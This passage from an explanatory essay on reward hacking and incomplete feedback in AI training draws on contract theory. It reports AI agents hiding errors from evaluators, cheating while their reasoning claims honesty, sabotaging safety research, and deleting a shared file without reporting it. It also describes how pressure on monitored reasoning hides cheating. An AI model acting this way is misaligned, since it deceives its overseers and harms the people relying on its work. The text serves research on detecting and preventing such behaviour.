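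G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′).

With enough comparisons, standard training maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average of G, written J. The evaluator overestimates an outcome by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a given policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the truly best policy:

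- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so the agent's results look better than they are.
- Overjustification: E⁻ and J are both lower, so the agent gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly best, and the best policy does not maximise J_obs, at least one of these failures occurs. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one. Since J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, it must also have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

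In the smallest example, an agent installs a driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by discarding the error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the second package does not appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. The next table shows two cases. In the first, the second installation succeeds with probability 0.5 and the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5. In the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.

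| Agent's policy | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, training teaches the agent to hide errors. A hidden failure is worth −5 in total, but the evaluator, which can't tell whether the agent failed or stopped, puts it at −2. In case 2, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it is hiding nothing.

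A more suspicious evaluator helps in case 1, where the agent logs its errors once the evaluator assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator and found that the agent's behaviour changed at exactly that threshold. But their program calculated the best policy for the learned reward, so the result confirms the formula but doesn't show how a language model would learn.

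### When training acts on the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts on this reasoning directly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

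- Terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent.
- Features of solutions that are associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The last figure is a share of the cheating, not of all tasks. If cheating grew by 26 per cent, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, while cheating that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though cheating had increased.

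In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Of this section's findings from language models, this comes closest to a test of contract theory, because the two runs differed in what the reward could depend on. The result fits Holmström's example in which a bonus rewards manipulating the measure. However, the evidence is limited because the run was small and not part of any production model.

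*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This keeps the model's reasoning informative but leaves a useful signal out of the reward. In contract-model terms, the designer gives a manipulable signal no weight in pay but still uses it to inspect the agent.

Reasoning can also become misleading without such pressure. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at AISI trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems, according to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. The models consistently learned to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the paper on these experiments, reports that when training penalised distance from the original model, the models cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem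 honestly. Perhaps honest-sounding reasoning stays closer to what the original model would have written. The penalty that limits how far a harmful response can spread may therefore make cheating harder to spot.

### Habits that outlast the reward

A trained model may carry a habit from one setting to another, whereas an agent in a contract model chooses afresh whenever its incentives change. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of cheating that did minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to spread.

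The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a related pattern that Anthropic found in 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

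The wider misbehaviour also depended on the instructions given during training. It fell sharply when they permitted cheating and rose when they strictly warned against it. Contract theory does not predict this, because permitting cheating does not change the reward for it. The instructions changed what the model learned from being rewarded. AISI's open models showed some of the same wider misbehaviour, but not reliably across models or runs.

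### Rewarding an auditor as well

A designer who can't check everything an agent does could train a second agent to check it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that answers questions and an auditor that can inspect the answers. The solver gets r_A for an acceptable answer and r_M if the auditor catches a bad one. It also gains Ω from misbehaving, for example because earlier training rewarded plausible guesses. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a bad answer and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for each inspection.

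If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would stop inspecting, and the solver would then misbehave. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixture that leaves each agent indifferent:

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers inspected = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

For example, let Ω be 0.5, r_A be 1 and r_M be −1, so the auditor inspects a quarter of the answers. If r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.5 and r_audit is 0.2, then 53 per cent of the answers are good. If the designer doubles the gap between the solver's rewards by lowering r_M to −3, the auditor inspects half as often, but the share of good answers stays at 53 per cent. Raising r_catch to 5 would increase that share to 87 per cent. In this model, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces inspections, but only the auditor's rewards change how often the solver behaves well.

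Agarwal and colleagues show that the agents' learning does not generally settle at this mixture. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver well behaved with few inspections.

One experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or abstained. The other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards for the two agents. After each of 80 rounds of training, it scored the results by the designer's own values: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. It then favoured reward sets that had recently scored well, while still trying the others.

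On separate problems, wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all samples when the rewards were adaptive. They ended at 60 per cent with a fixed version of the detailed rewards, 61 per cent with a fixed reward for correctness and 62 per cent when the solver trained alone.

Part of the improvement came from answering less often. The adaptive solver submitted wrong programs for 57 per cent of 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, compared with 84 per cent under the fixed reward for correctness. The solver with the fixed reward could therefore have solved at most 16 per cent. The adaptive solver solved fewer, so it must have given no complete answer to more than a quarter of the problems. At least 78 per cent of the programs it submitted were wrong, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the designer's own measure.

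Agarwal and colleagues trained each method only once. Their comparison also does not isolate the benefit of changing rewards over time, because they did not run most of the eight reward sets as fixed alternatives. They did not test the equilibrium formula by varying a penalty and measuring how often the auditor inspected. Their rewards depended on whether the programs passed real tests, so the designer had better information than the evaluator who sees only a log.

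### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating rates differ widely between models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

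Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave agents harder tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's data refer to a file that contains the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. The overall cheating rate is the average over ten categories, one of which measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's views.

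| Model | Gray Swan, per cent | CheatBench, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 9.5 | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 75 |

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan (2026) gives only a range of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent, which covers several models.

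Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra rarely cheated on Gray Swan's tasks but cheated in almost half of CheatBench. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in CheatBench's writing tasks, yet it opened a planted proof in 62 per cent of the mathematics tasks. Small changes in wording also matter. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask for a demonstration of ability with other players instead of a win against the best chess programs.

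Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than others. In one protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next step.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

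These tests show that agents find and use actions the task-setter did not want, which is what Carroll's principal fears. But the large differences between models suggest that a designer need not treat every agent as the worst case. The tests do not vary the agents' rewards, so they can't show whether a different reward would have prevented the cheating.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

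A designer could respond to incomplete feedback by training for the worst reward function that is consistent with it. Let F be the set of reward functions she considers possible, π the policy she is training and π₀ its original version. She then chooses π to maximise

min over r in F of { E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] } − β R(π‖π₀),

where R is relative entropy, as before. The expression subtracts the original policy's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in value. Without a common baseline, adding a constant to one reward function could change which is the worst.

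The ambiguity here is about the designer's own values, whereas Carroll's principal knows what she values but not what the agent can do. Carroll's guarantee therefore does not apply to this method, even though it uses the same maxmin rule.

Lang and colleagues show how large F can be even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. In the installation example, the evaluator sees the same message after a success whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, her feedback determines only the average of their total rewards, which is 11. Rewards of 11 − x for an ordinary success and 11 + x for one with error messages switched off therefore fit her feedback equally well for any x. In case 1, rewards of 1 − y for stopping and −5 + y for a hidden failure also fit equally well for any y.

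Training that ignores this ambiguity may pick a bad reward from the set. In four tests on their small examples, Lang and colleagues trained a reward model that accounted for what the evaluator could see. It led to the best policy in three tests, while standard training never did. In the remaining test, case 1, the agent still hid errors. With x = 1 and y = 0, for instance, hiding errors appears to be worth 3.5 and logging them 3.

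The worst-case rule can fix this. Suppose that x and y can each lie anywhere between −b and b, that the original policy stops after the driver, and that β is zero. The agent's guaranteed gain over stopping is then

- 2.5 − 1.5b if it tries and logs errors;
- 2 − 2b if it tries and hides them.

If b is below 5/3, the agent tries the installation and logs any errors, which is the best policy. If b is larger, it stops after the driver and loses 2.5 in true value per task. The designer cannot learn from the feedback what b should be, so she faces the same difficulty as a maxmin principal choosing her uncertainty set. Lang and colleagues leave the design of conservative learning methods to future work.

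### Several reward models

A designer could instead train several reward models on the same kind of feedback and use the lowest score for each response. This guards against errors that only some of the models make. It is more cautious than the objective above, because the model that gives the lowest score can differ from one response to the next.

In the earlier example of the political question, a reward model scored a worthless answer at 10, and training on its scores made that answer almost certain. Suppose a second reward model correctly scores that answer at 0, and both models score the left-leaning and neutral answers correctly. Training on the average score then produces the worthless answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent when training on the lower of the two scores.

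When training uses the lower score, one overly harsh reward model can block an improvement. If the second model also scored the neutral answer at 1 instead of 2, training would leave that answer at about 10 per cent instead of raising it to 23. The user would get 1.10 on average instead of 1.23, barely more than the 1.09 from the original model. A softer rule subtracts a multiple of the models' disagreement from their average score, which lets the designer adjust how much ordinary performance she gives up.

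Neither rule helps if all the reward models are wrong in the same way. In case 1 of the installation example, every reward model fitted in the standard way would eventually assign a value of 4.5 to hiding errors and 3.5 to logging them. More feedback of the same kind would only bring the models' estimates closer together. To represent her real ambiguity, the designer needs to ask what the evaluators could not see, or pay for some feedback from evaluators who can see everything.

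### Reweighting the comparisons

Distributionally robust training applies the same caution to the mix of comparisons instead of the reward. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a comparison, which is large if the model favours the answer that the evaluator rejected. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data P. The robust version minimises

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ], subject to R(Q‖P) ≤ ρ,

so an imaginary opponent can give more weight to the comparisons on which the model does badly. If the designer charges the opponent θ per unit of relative entropy instead of setting a limit, the objective becomes θ ln E_P[e^(ℓ/θ)], the counterpart for losses of multiplier preferences.

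Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from one group of users and 20 per cent from another. One model has a loss of 0.2 on the first group and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.36. Another has a loss of 0.4 on both. Ordinary training favours the first model. With θ = 0.5, the first model's robust loss is 0.49 and the second's is still 0.4, so the designer would choose the second despite its slightly higher average loss. This is useful if the second group may be more common after deployment than in the data.

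However, reweighting can't correct an error that runs through all the data. If the agent had removed the errors from every log the evaluators saw, no reweighting of their comparisons would reveal the hidden failures.
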